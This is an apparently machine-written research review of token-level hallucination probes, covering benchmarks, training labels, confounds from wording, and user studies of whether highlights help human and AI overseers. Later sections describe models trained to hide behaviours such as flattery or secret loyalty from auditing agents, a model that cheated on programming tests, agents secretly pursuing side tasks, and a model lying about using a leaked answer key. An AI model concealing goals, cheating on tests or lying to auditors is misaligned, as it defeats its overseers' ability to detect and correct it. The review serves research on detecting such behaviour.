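Annotators disagree with one another, which limits the score we can expect from a highlight. In the data of DeYoung and colleagues, individual annotators had an average token F1 of 0.80 against the majority on film reviews, but only 0.62 on passages that answer a yes-or-no question. Each annotator's own marks count towards the majority, so agreement with someone outside the group would probably be lower. Some annotators also stopped once they had marked enough to justify the label, so a highlight on other, equally good evidence loses precision.

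Newer benchmarks apply the same scores to errors in text that language models wrote. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six human-annotated datasets into 6,461 examples of question answering, summarisation, translation and other tasks. The best detector, a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on RAGTruth, had an average F1 of 0.52. RAGTruth is a collection of answers written from supplied documents, and the detector scored 0.87 on its questions but 0.33 and 0.44 on two sets of open questions. GPT-5-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, averaged 0.50 when prompted to reason first, and its scores varied much less between tasks. Huang and Lane tested no probes, but their results show that matching human-marked errors across datasets is hard.

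An F1 of 0.5 can understate how many errors a model found. GPT-5-mini's highlights overlapped with 75% of the marked passages, but the boundaries often differed by 20 words or more. GPT-5.4 then examined the passages that GPT-5-mini had missed completely and attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human annotators. That figure may be too high, because two models from one developer could miss the same errors. Even so, a low score on such a benchmark partly reflects how the annotators marked the passages.

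### Probes that learn from marked errors

Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label names, dates and other entities as "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". They counted the last two labels as hallucinated, so their probe is also trained to flag true details that are hard to find online.

If *p*ᵢ is the probe's probability for token *i*, training minimises

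(1 − *ω*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢ BCE(*y*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) + *ω* Σₛ BCE(*y*ₛ, max *p*ᵢ for *i* in *s*)

BCE is the penalty used in logistic regression. The first sum covers every token, and the label *y*ᵢ is 1 inside a hallucinated entity and 0 elsewhere. The weight *c*ᵢ is 10 inside any entity and 1 outside, because ordinary words greatly outnumber entities. The second sum covers each entity *s* and uses only its highest-scoring token. *ω* rises from 0 to 1 during training. At first the probe has to score every token of "born in 2002" as wrong, but by the end one high score is enough. For a supported entity, every token still has to score low.

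As *ω* approaches 1 under this schedule, words outside entities drop out of the penalty. As a side effect, late training no longer discourages highlighting them.

The next table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B. Semantic entropy is an alternative method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The adapters are small trainable additions to the language model's layers.

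| Test | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC | Probe with adapters, AUROC | Errors the adapter probe caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

For the factual and medical answers, the AUROC compares only entities, each scored by its highest token. Highlighting "of" or "the" can't lower it, and neither can highlighting the wrong token within a false name. In mathematics, where there are no entities to compare, the whole solution gets the score of its highest token. The results therefore show that the probe ranks entities well, but not that it leaves the rest of the text unhighlighted. The adapters also change the model's activations, so the best results come from a model that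 training has altered to make errors easier to detect.

If a long answer contained 100 entities, 20 of them fabricated, the adapter probe would colour about 14 of the fabricated ones and 8 of the others at the table's 10% false-alarm rate. More than a third of the coloured entities would therefore not be fabricated. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for high-stakes use. When they made the model stop and decline to answer once a token's score passed a threshold, it lost about half of its correct answers before errors fell meaningfully.

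They also checked Claude's labels. A person who searched the web for 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In a second check, they planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

The AUROCs look suspiciously high given those error rates. If half of all entities were false, about 84% of the flagged ones would be false, along with 19% of the unflagged ones. A perfect detector of falsity would then score only 0.5 + (0.84 − 0.19)/2 = 0.82 against Claude's labels, and no other share of false entities would raise that noticeably. The probes scored 0.87 and 0.90. Either Claude makes fewer mistakes on ordinary answers than on planted errors, which is quite possible because planted errors may be unusually subtle, or its mistakes follow patterns that the probes learned to predict. In the second case,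 the colours would partly show Claude's labelling habits.

Some errors have no false word to mark. For example, "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" mentions a real academy and a real year, and is wrong only about the person. In such cases, Claude tended to mark the whole phrase. The median mark was five tokens long, but a tenth were about 13 tokens or longer.

The small Qwen2.5-0.5B experiment, whose mean-pooled probe failed to pick out the errors, had more success with token-level labels. Claude 3.5 Haiku marked the exact tokens that made an answer wrong, and a logistic regression probe learned from 114 labelled answers. On new answers of the same kind, the probe mostly highlighted only the false word. It also classified whole answers better than a mean-pooled probe trained on more than 600 answers, although the two were tested on different answers. It failed on some city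 names and long words, and worked only partly on plain statements outside the question-and-answer format. The experiment discarded the roughly 30% of wrong answers in which Haiku found no false tokens, and this probably made the task easier.

In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned whole models to highlight errors in GPT-4o-mini's solutions to mathematics problems. Four other models labelled the training errors, and GPT-5 and o3 labelled the test errors. On one widely used set of problems, training raised the token F1 (out of 100) of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 10 to 64, and that of the 8-billion-parameter version from 49 to 65. The larger model still did better on correct solutions, where it highlighted 1.3% of tokens against the smaller one's 5.2%. The similar F1 scores after training suggest that much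 of what the models learned was what labelled errors look like, since a very small model can't have gained the larger one's mathematical ability from labelled examples.

### What a match is worth

A probe trained on token labels could be detecting the model's judgement that a word is false, or only the model's unfamiliarity with a name. Either signal would highlight many of the same words, because invented details are often unfamiliar. If 90% of hallucinated entities and 10% of supported ones were unfamiliar, a probe that detected only unfamiliarity would have an AUROC of 0.90, as good as the adapter probe's.

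Training a probe on labels that mark the false words rewards any signal that reproduces those labels. If its highlights also match the labels on new text of the same kind, the signal is reliable there, which is valuable for catching errors, but the match doesn't identify the signal. A match would be better evidence if the probe had not been trained to produce it. A mean-pooled probe is trained only on whether an answer contains a falsehood somewhere, so if it consistently highlighted the false word, it would have located that word without being shown where it was. Researchers turned to token labels because such probes give scattered scores, so the cleanest heatmaps come from probes that were trained to produce them.

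The mathematics result of Obeso and colleagues is more informative. Their probes were trained on entities, yet detected wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.86 without adapters. Nothing in training rewarded this, so the probes had picked up something broader than fabricated names. They may still not be detecting falsity itself, because perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its own words, reached an AUROC of 0.78 on the same solutions with no training.

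Shifting every label one token later and retraining the probe would measure how much of the highlights' neatness comes from the labels. This control was proposed in the small Qwen experiment but not run. If the retrained probe highlighted the words after the errors just as neatly, neat highlights would be weak evidence about where the model represents the error.

Moving the labels back one token in "The capital of France is London" would train the probe to highlight "is". The activation at "is" is identical in the true version of the sentence, so the probe would fail whatever the model represents. Moving the labels forward is a fairer test, but the next token can legitimately hold information about the error because attention carries it there. Moving them several tokens, or labelling an arbitrary later word such as the next "the", would show how far the labels can move the highlights.

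### When one model reads another's text

A highlight from a probe on Llama may not show what Llama itself represents as false. Other models wrote well over half of the roughly 25,000 answers that Obeso and colleagues used to train their main probes. They also trained an adapter probe for each of five models on that model's own answers, then ran it on answers from the other four. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own text.

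In these tests, the highlights come from a probe on the model that reads the text, and that model's activations depend only on the text. If one writer gives a wrong date by mistake and another gives it as a lie, in the same words, the highlights will be the same. The probe can therefore find errors, but it can't distinguish a lie from a mistake unless the surrounding text reveals the writer's intent. A probe on the writer's own activations might distinguish them, because those activations can also reflect private instructions and reasoning.

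Obeso and colleagues take the small losses to mean that their probes mostly capture features of factuality that models share. Large models learn many of the same facts, so a probe on one can plausibly detect what another has made up. Probes on larger models did better on text from every model, and every probe did better on text from smaller models. Both patterns fit this explanation if a probe can detect an error only when its model has learned the relevant facts.

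The same patterns would appear if the probes relied on cues in the wording. Larger models are better at picking up such cues, and in this experiment they also had more adapter parameters to train. Small models may invent details in a more stereotyped way.

The same question applies to *observer* models, which only read text they did not write. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2 models a news article or story followed by a sentence that either agreed with it or did not. A linear probe on the activation at the final full stop had F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99 on two sets of news articles.

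O'Neill and colleagues ran the probe on a million passages of unrelated text, and the results made it less clear what the probe detects. They found no common feature among the highest-scoring passages, but the lowest-scoring ones were consistently repeated text, such as quoted forum posts and formulaic religious language. Steering gave a similar result. Pushing a small Gemma model strongly along the probe's direction raised the share of its news summaries with unsupported content to 86% and cut repetition to below 5%, while pushing it the other way raised repetition to 84%. A probe for novelty would do very well on this task, because invented summary sentences add something new while supported ones repeat the source.

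A harder test used purpose-built stories whose last sentence may contradict the first, as when a man who has been bald for ten years goes for a haircut. The probe's F1 was 0.75 on these, against 0.66 for a measure of word overlap. If the two endings are equally common, always answering "contradiction" would score 0.67. In that case, the overlap measure is no better than a constant answer, and the probe is only modestly better. A larger Gemma model reached 0.84, which is harder to explain by novelty alone.

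*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) used real errors. Its probes averaged an observer model's activations over an answer to detect claims that the supplied documents didn't support. On RAGTruth answers from six models, including GPT-4, probes on four observer models had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89. Leaving out one of the six models' answers during training lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02.

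The same observers did much worse when the researchers asked them whether the answer contained anything unsupported, with AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.73. Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that the activations carry information that the model's stated verdict does not. That may be right, but the comparison favored the probe. It had learned what RAGTruth's annotators count as unsupported from 15,090 answers, whereas the observer had a single untuned prompt. The researchers warn that their training and test data follow the same annotation convention, so the probe could be tracking that convention. On a second dataset, their probes transferred better to question answering, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94, than to summaries, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.70.

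### How much the wording gives away

Testing how well a classifier does with the text alone is a simple way to separate the two explanations. Rathmayr and colleagues found that the length of an answer predicts unsupported content with an AUROC of 0.66. A text detector fine-tuned on the same annotations reached 0.86, close to the probes. But that detector is a small language model, so its success doesn't prove that the cues are superficial. Word counts make a stricter baseline because they contain no knowledge of the world.

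Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with perplexity, semantic entropy and similar measures, none of which was trained on Claude's labels. A text classifier trained on the same labels would be a more informative comparison. If it highlighted the same entities, the probes' advantage over semantic entropy would reflect the labels more than the activations. Comparing dates only with dates, and people only with people, would remove any benefit from flagging the kinds of entity that are most often wrong.

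Some datasets are so easy to exploit that a good result on them means little. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, four of which supply ready-made answers instead of letting the model write its own. On one of these four, HaluEval, comparing the words of the false answers with those of the correct ones gave an AUROC of 0.98. This comparison can't be used in practice because it needs the correct answer, but it shows how much the wording differed. A probe that uses changes between layers scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same questions.

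Not every probe relies on such cues. An older design that reads only the last token scored 0.54 on HaluEval, hardly better than guessing. On HaluBench, whose answers Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe as freely generated, both probes reached 0.91 while the text comparison reached 0.77. That gap is decent evidence that activations contain information beyond the wording.

The same paper also shows that a poor result can mislead. Its two probes were close to chance on RAGTruth, yet Rathmayr and colleagues got nearly 0.9 on it. The most likely reason is that Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on only about 400 answers, each described by up to 49,164 numbers. Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090 answers, but even their probes dropped to between 0.79 and 0.85 when they did not limit overfitting carefully.

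Evidence from probes for other properties is mixed on how much probes depend on words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests using pairs such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". The same alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless requests, which makes them hard for a text classifier to tell apart, and the probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On a second collection, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

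*Structured but Silent* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for the text classifiers. Probes can evidently use activations to make judgements that simple text classifiers miss, although neither property that the probes predicted is falsity.

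Format can confound probe results as much as vocabulary can. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe to identify three kinds of reasoning, each represented by a different benchmark, and it reached 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance after they removed everything in the activations that was linearly predictable from the benchmark's name, the number of answer options and the length of the response.

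The paper's title claims more than this result supports. Each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so subtracting the benchmark's influence also subtracts any real difference in reasoning, and accuracy was almost certain to fall to chance. The paper does establish that perfect accuracy on such data can't distinguish a difference in reasoning from a difference in benchmark.

Better training data can make a probe less sensitive to format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), a probe meant to recognise test prompts also flagged 94.5% of ordinary prompts rewritten in the style of a benchmark. Training the probe on both kinds of prompt in both formats cut the error rate to 7.2%. Truth probes are also sensitive to format, so similar training data could help them. Von Klinski and colleagues found that a probe trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly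 in chats, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that asking a model whether a statement is correct considerably changes the probe direction.

For token labels, pairing would mean that every kind of word and phrasing is false as often as it is true. This would remove cues in the text, but a probe could still track unfamiliarity instead of belief.

### When the model is wrong

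Most false sentences in these benchmarks tell us little about what a probe detects, because the model's judgments match the annotators' labels. The useful cases are the ones the model gets wrong.

| Statement | Annotators' mark | Model's belief | A probe that reproduces the marks | A probe that reads belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known error | False | False | Colours it | Colours it |
| A misconception the model shares | False | True | Colours it | Leaves it plain |
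| A surprising event after the model's training ended | True | False | Leaves it plain | Colours it |
| A well-known truth | True | True | Leaves it plain | Leaves it plain |

On the two middle rows, a probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would always be wrong by the annotators' standard, so its faithfulness would lower its benchmark score. A probe that highlighted the shared misconceptions would score better. But its only information about the facts comes from the model and the text, so it would have to be using either a cue in the wording or something the model represents but doesn't act on.

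A researcher can find such cases by asking the model about each statement in several wordings and keeping the statements on which it answers consistently. Lu did something similar with judgements of whole answers. For token highlights, the same comparison would use the false words that annotators marked and the model consistently accepts.

An example from Hollinsworth and colleagues comes close to separating belief from wording. They gave Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, a multiple-choice question with a leaked answer key. In one transcript, the key gave the answer the model would have chosen anyway. In the other, it gave a wrong answer, which the model adopted without mentioning the key. The researchers then asked a follow-up question and inserted the reply "Yes.", which was true in the first transcript and a lie in the second. The probe's score, measured relative to the reply "No.",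 was higher for that lie than for any of the 197 honest cases from the same model. However, the second transcript contains a visible argument for a wrong answer, so the texts before "Yes." are not equivalent.

Invented facts would allow a cleaner comparison. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model on documents in which Ada Brook is mayor of a fictional town, Marlby, and another copy on the same documents with Tom Reed as mayor. Both copies would then read the same two sentences. The table gives hypothetical scores at the last token of the mayor's name.

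| Sentence | Copy that learned "Ada Brook" | Copy that learned "Tom Reed" |
|---|---|---|
| The mayor of Marlby is Ada Brook. | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| The mayor of Marlby is Tom Reed. | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The calculation used earlier for cities and countries removes any fixed difference between the names or the copies, and gives an effect of disbelief of (2.1 + 2.5 − 0.3 − 0.9)/2 = 1.7. A text-only detector would get exactly zero, because it would give both copies the same score for each sentence. There is also no fact about Marlby for an annotator to look up. The design follows advice from Jayabahu, who recommends varying what a model says independently of what is true, so that a probe can't succeed by tracking the words.

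The researcher would train the probe on the original model and apply it unchanged to both copies. Fine-tuning could move the activations too far for this to work, but the experiments by Tsatsos suggest this is unlikely. Much heavier training rotated the direction that separates safe from unsafe requests by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the original probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.03 on the requests used to develop it and 0.05 on the second collection.

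Each copy would also assign the unfamiliar name a low probability, so a probe that detects improbable words would pass. To check whether the probe detects improbable words or words that contradict what the copy learned, the researcher could put another sentence first: "An old guidebook names Ada Brook as mayor of Marlby, and its entry reads as follows." Both copies would then assign her name a higher probability. If the copy that learned "Tom Reed" still gives that answer when asked who the mayor is, but "Ada Brook" is no longer highlighted, the probe was responding to the name's low probability.

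## Whether highlights help overseers judge better

An overseer might reasonably not care if a probe turned out to respond to unfamiliar names rather than to falsity. On a practical view, a highlight is worth showing if people who see it make better decisions than people who don't, whether or not it is faithful to anything inside the model. A spell checker's red underline, for example, helps writers without explaining anything.

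No published study appears to have shown reviewers a truth probe's highlights and measured their decisions. The existing evidence comes from other kinds of highlights and is mixed.

### Faster checking and more missed errors

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, prompted language models to tag the key facts in a question and the phrases in their own answers that rely on those facts. The display then coloured the tagged phrases. The model generated these highlights as part of its answer, so they don't come from a probe. They mark apparent support rather than suspected errors.

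The user study used 120 responses to arithmetic and reading questions, and half of the responses were wrong. Each of 63 students judged ten responses as correct or incorrect, with at most two minutes per response. Some students saw only highlighted responses, and the others saw the same responses without highlights. The figures after ± show the spread.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
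| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Accuracy when the model was right | 84.5% ± 20.3 | 78.8% ± 28.3 |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 54.8% ± 30.1 | 72.2% ± 22.0 |

The harm is better established than the benefit. If the spreads are standard deviations across students and the two groups were about the same size, the loss on wrong answers is about 2.6 standard errors and the gain on right answers is less than one.

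The highlights also seem to have made students more willing to call a response correct without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Students accepted about 65% of highlighted responses and 53% of plain ones, though only half were correct.

Nguyen and colleagues reply that models are usually right in practice, so highlights should still improve reviewers' accuracy over a whole dataset. Their figures support this when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, reviewers would judge 81.5% of answers correctly with highlights and 78.2% without. But overall accuracy is a poor measure for an overseer whose job is to find the wrong answers. Of every 100 wrong answers, reviewers would accept about 45 with highlights and 28 without.

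Highlights that mark uncertainty may instead make people too distrustful. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. A probe's highlights could make readers warier of the coloured words and less careful with the rest.

A related experiment suggests that people do better when a display gives them something to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult questions with help from a language model. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Adding clickable sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. A highlight alone is more like an explanation than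 a source, since it offers no outside evidence.

### Trust is not the same as better decisions

Much of the research on factuality displays measures what people like or trust. According to Warren and colleagues, Do and colleagues (2025) found that highlighting text by its factuality made answers easier to validate and increased trust, compared with plain text. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people preferred a display that coloured every phrase by its score. Those who had rated a faulty answer as accurate trusted the model less after the scores showed where the answer was wrong.

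The two studies are consistent even though trust rose in one and fell in the other, because the right amount of trust depends on the answer. However, the researchers in the 2024 study wrote both the response and its scores by hand to test the display. A real detector would also colour some true phrases and miss some false ones.

Warren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, in which 5,151 people saw answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine with different signs of confidence, with sources, or with neither. The signs slightly changed how people perceived the chatbot, but this effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. In separate interviews with eight users, some took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that high confidence meant the system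 had already double-checked.

### Errors in the unmarked text

That last misreading is especially risky with highlights, because they leave most of an answer unmarked. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a probe that marks phrases in an answer and scores how uncertain each one is. They warn that readers of a partly highlighted answer may reasonably conclude that someone has checked the rest.

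Their own results show how harmful this could be. Five independent annotators checked 2,000 phrases against outside references and judged 18.6% of them wrong. Among the 80% of phrases with the lowest probe scores, the error rate was 10.5%. If a display highlighted only the other 20%, the unhighlighted text would still contain about 45% of all the errors (0.8 × 10.5 / 18.6).

Some of these errors are hard for the probe to learn to detect. Its training labels measure how often 20 other answers from the same model contradict a phrase, so a mistake that the model makes consistently gets a low score. At a cut-off of 0.5, the labels miss about 39% of the phrases that annotators judged wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain signs of uncertainty that don't appear in the sampled answers, but training on these labels penalises the probe for marking phrases that those answers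 rarely contradict.

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed how people treat unmarked text. Their system highlights doubtful passages, ranks them and explains what might be wrong with each. It scores most passages using signals recorded while the model writes. Eighteen regular users of language models each checked two long answers, one with U-Lens and one with every sentence labeled as having low, medium or high support. They could make only five checks per answer.

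With U-Lens, people finished in 22 minutes instead of 29, and wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on passages without errors, instead of 1.75. Their verdicts on the checked passages were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the labels, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The 72.5% is disappointing because about 97% of the passages reviewers checked with U-Lens contained an error, so calling every passage wrong would have scored higher. Pointing to a real error is evidently not enough to make a reviewer recognise it, although some of the shortfall may come from reviewers who decided that a passage was unverifiable.

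One participant said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another spent extra time looking for problems outside the marked passages. The main outcomes don't include the number of errors left in unmarked text, so the study can't show which reaction mattered more. The study also had no plain-text condition. The ranking and explanations may have helped more than the highlights.

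### Internal evidence for AI auditors

The overseer may also be an AI system, which could read far more internal evidence than a person. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, and 35.5% of runs succeeded when the agent could only chat with the model.

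The researchers then gave the agent one extra tool at a time. The best three tools, which had a second model write many varied prompts for the target, used no internal evidence and raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Five other tools used the target's internals. These raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing.

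Hollinsworth and colleagues cite this as a case where internal evidence did not help an auditing agent. That is about right for the average over all 56 models, where the gains and losses roughly cancel, but the evidence did help on the easier models.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal useful evidence without helping the agent. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering the models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. By analogy, a probe's AUROC may be a poor guide to how much its highlights help a reviewer.

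None of the five tools shows highlights from a falsity probe, so their results apply to such highlights only indirectly. Natural language autoencoders, a newer kind of internal evidence, have done better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. An auditor can read a description for each token.

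According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, agents that had these descriptions but no access to the training data found the cause of a deliberately misaligned model's misbehavior in 12% of runs. Agents limited to conversation or sparse autoencoders almost never found it. The descriptions helped even though they sometimes contain false details and nothing in their training explicitly rewards faithfulness. This supports the practical view, although 12% is still a low success rate.

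### A trial with shuffled highlights

A direct test would give reviewers the same long answers, containing known errors, with one of four displays per reviewer: real probe highlights, shuffled highlights, highlights from a text-only classifier, or no highlights. Before the trial, the researchers would fix the probe's threshold and sort the errors by whether the probe catches them. Reviewers would then have a limited time to mark every statement they thought was false. The researchers would also count true statements marked as false, since reviewers could find every error by marking everything.

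Suppose the answers contain 100 errors, of which the probe catches 60. The results below are invented.

| Display | Found among the 60 caught errors | Found among the 40 missed errors | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Shuffled highlights | 27 | 18 | 45 |
| Text-only classifier | 42 | 14 | 56 |
| Real probe highlights | 48 | 10 | 58 |

Comparing reviews done with real highlights to reviews done with none measures how useful the highlights are. Here the highlights improve reviewers' overall results, but a single overall score would not show that reviewers find only half as many of the errors the probe misses as they do without highlights.

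The shuffled display tests whether the position of the colours matters. It should move each highlight to a similar phrase in the same answer, such as from one date to another, because reviewers would quickly distrust a display that coloured "of" and "the". This also keeps the amount of colour in each answer the same. If shuffled highlights worked as well as real ones, the benefit would have to come from something other than position, such as colour making people read more slowly. In the table, shuffled highlights do worse than no highlights, so colour in the wrong places distracts reviewers.

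The text-only classifier should be trained on the same labels as the probe and highlight the same number of phrases. If its highlights helped reviewers as much as the probe's did, reviewers would gain nothing from the probe's access to activations, at least on these errors. The probe's highlights could still be faithful, because two methods can highlight the same words for different reasons.

Text-only detectors can perform almost as well as probes. In one test of detecting AI agents that were secretly pursuing a side task, the best probe from Hollinsworth and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.987, while the best monitor that read only the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.977. The probes were far cheaper to run, which may be a better practical argument for them than the small gain in accuracy.

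The trial could also include pairs like that team's identical denials of a hidden goal, where one model is telling the truth and the other is lying. A text-only classifier must give both denials the same highlights. If reviewers told them apart better with the probe's highlights, the extra information would have to come from the models' activations, although it might be about something other than falsity.

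None of the four displays tests whether the colours are faithful to what the model represents as false. A faithful probe could help reviewers less, because it would leave the model's own misconceptions uncoloured. Faithfulness matters more for predicting whether a benefit will last. In the invented results, reviewers find 50% of errors with plain text. With highlights, they find 80% of the errors the probe catches and 25% of those it misses, so highlights help only if the probe catches more than about 45% of errors. If it caught 40% on a new topic, reviewers would find 47 errors out of 100, fewer than with plain text.

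Obeso and colleagues' adapter probe, which caught 72% of fabricated entities in long factual answers, would be well above that line. But a probe that responds to unfamiliar names could fall below it when a model starts lying about familiar ones, and the reviewers couldn't tell. Someone who relies only on the practical view would need to repeat the trial whenever the kind of error changed.

The trial would need about 500 people, 125 for each of the four displays, to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two displays. This assumes that individual reviewers' scores vary as much as they did in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, where the spread was about 28 percentage points. AI reviewers would be much cheaper, and the same model could judge every answer under all four displays without remembering the earlier ones. But their results might not carry over to people, who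 get tired and skip the plain text.
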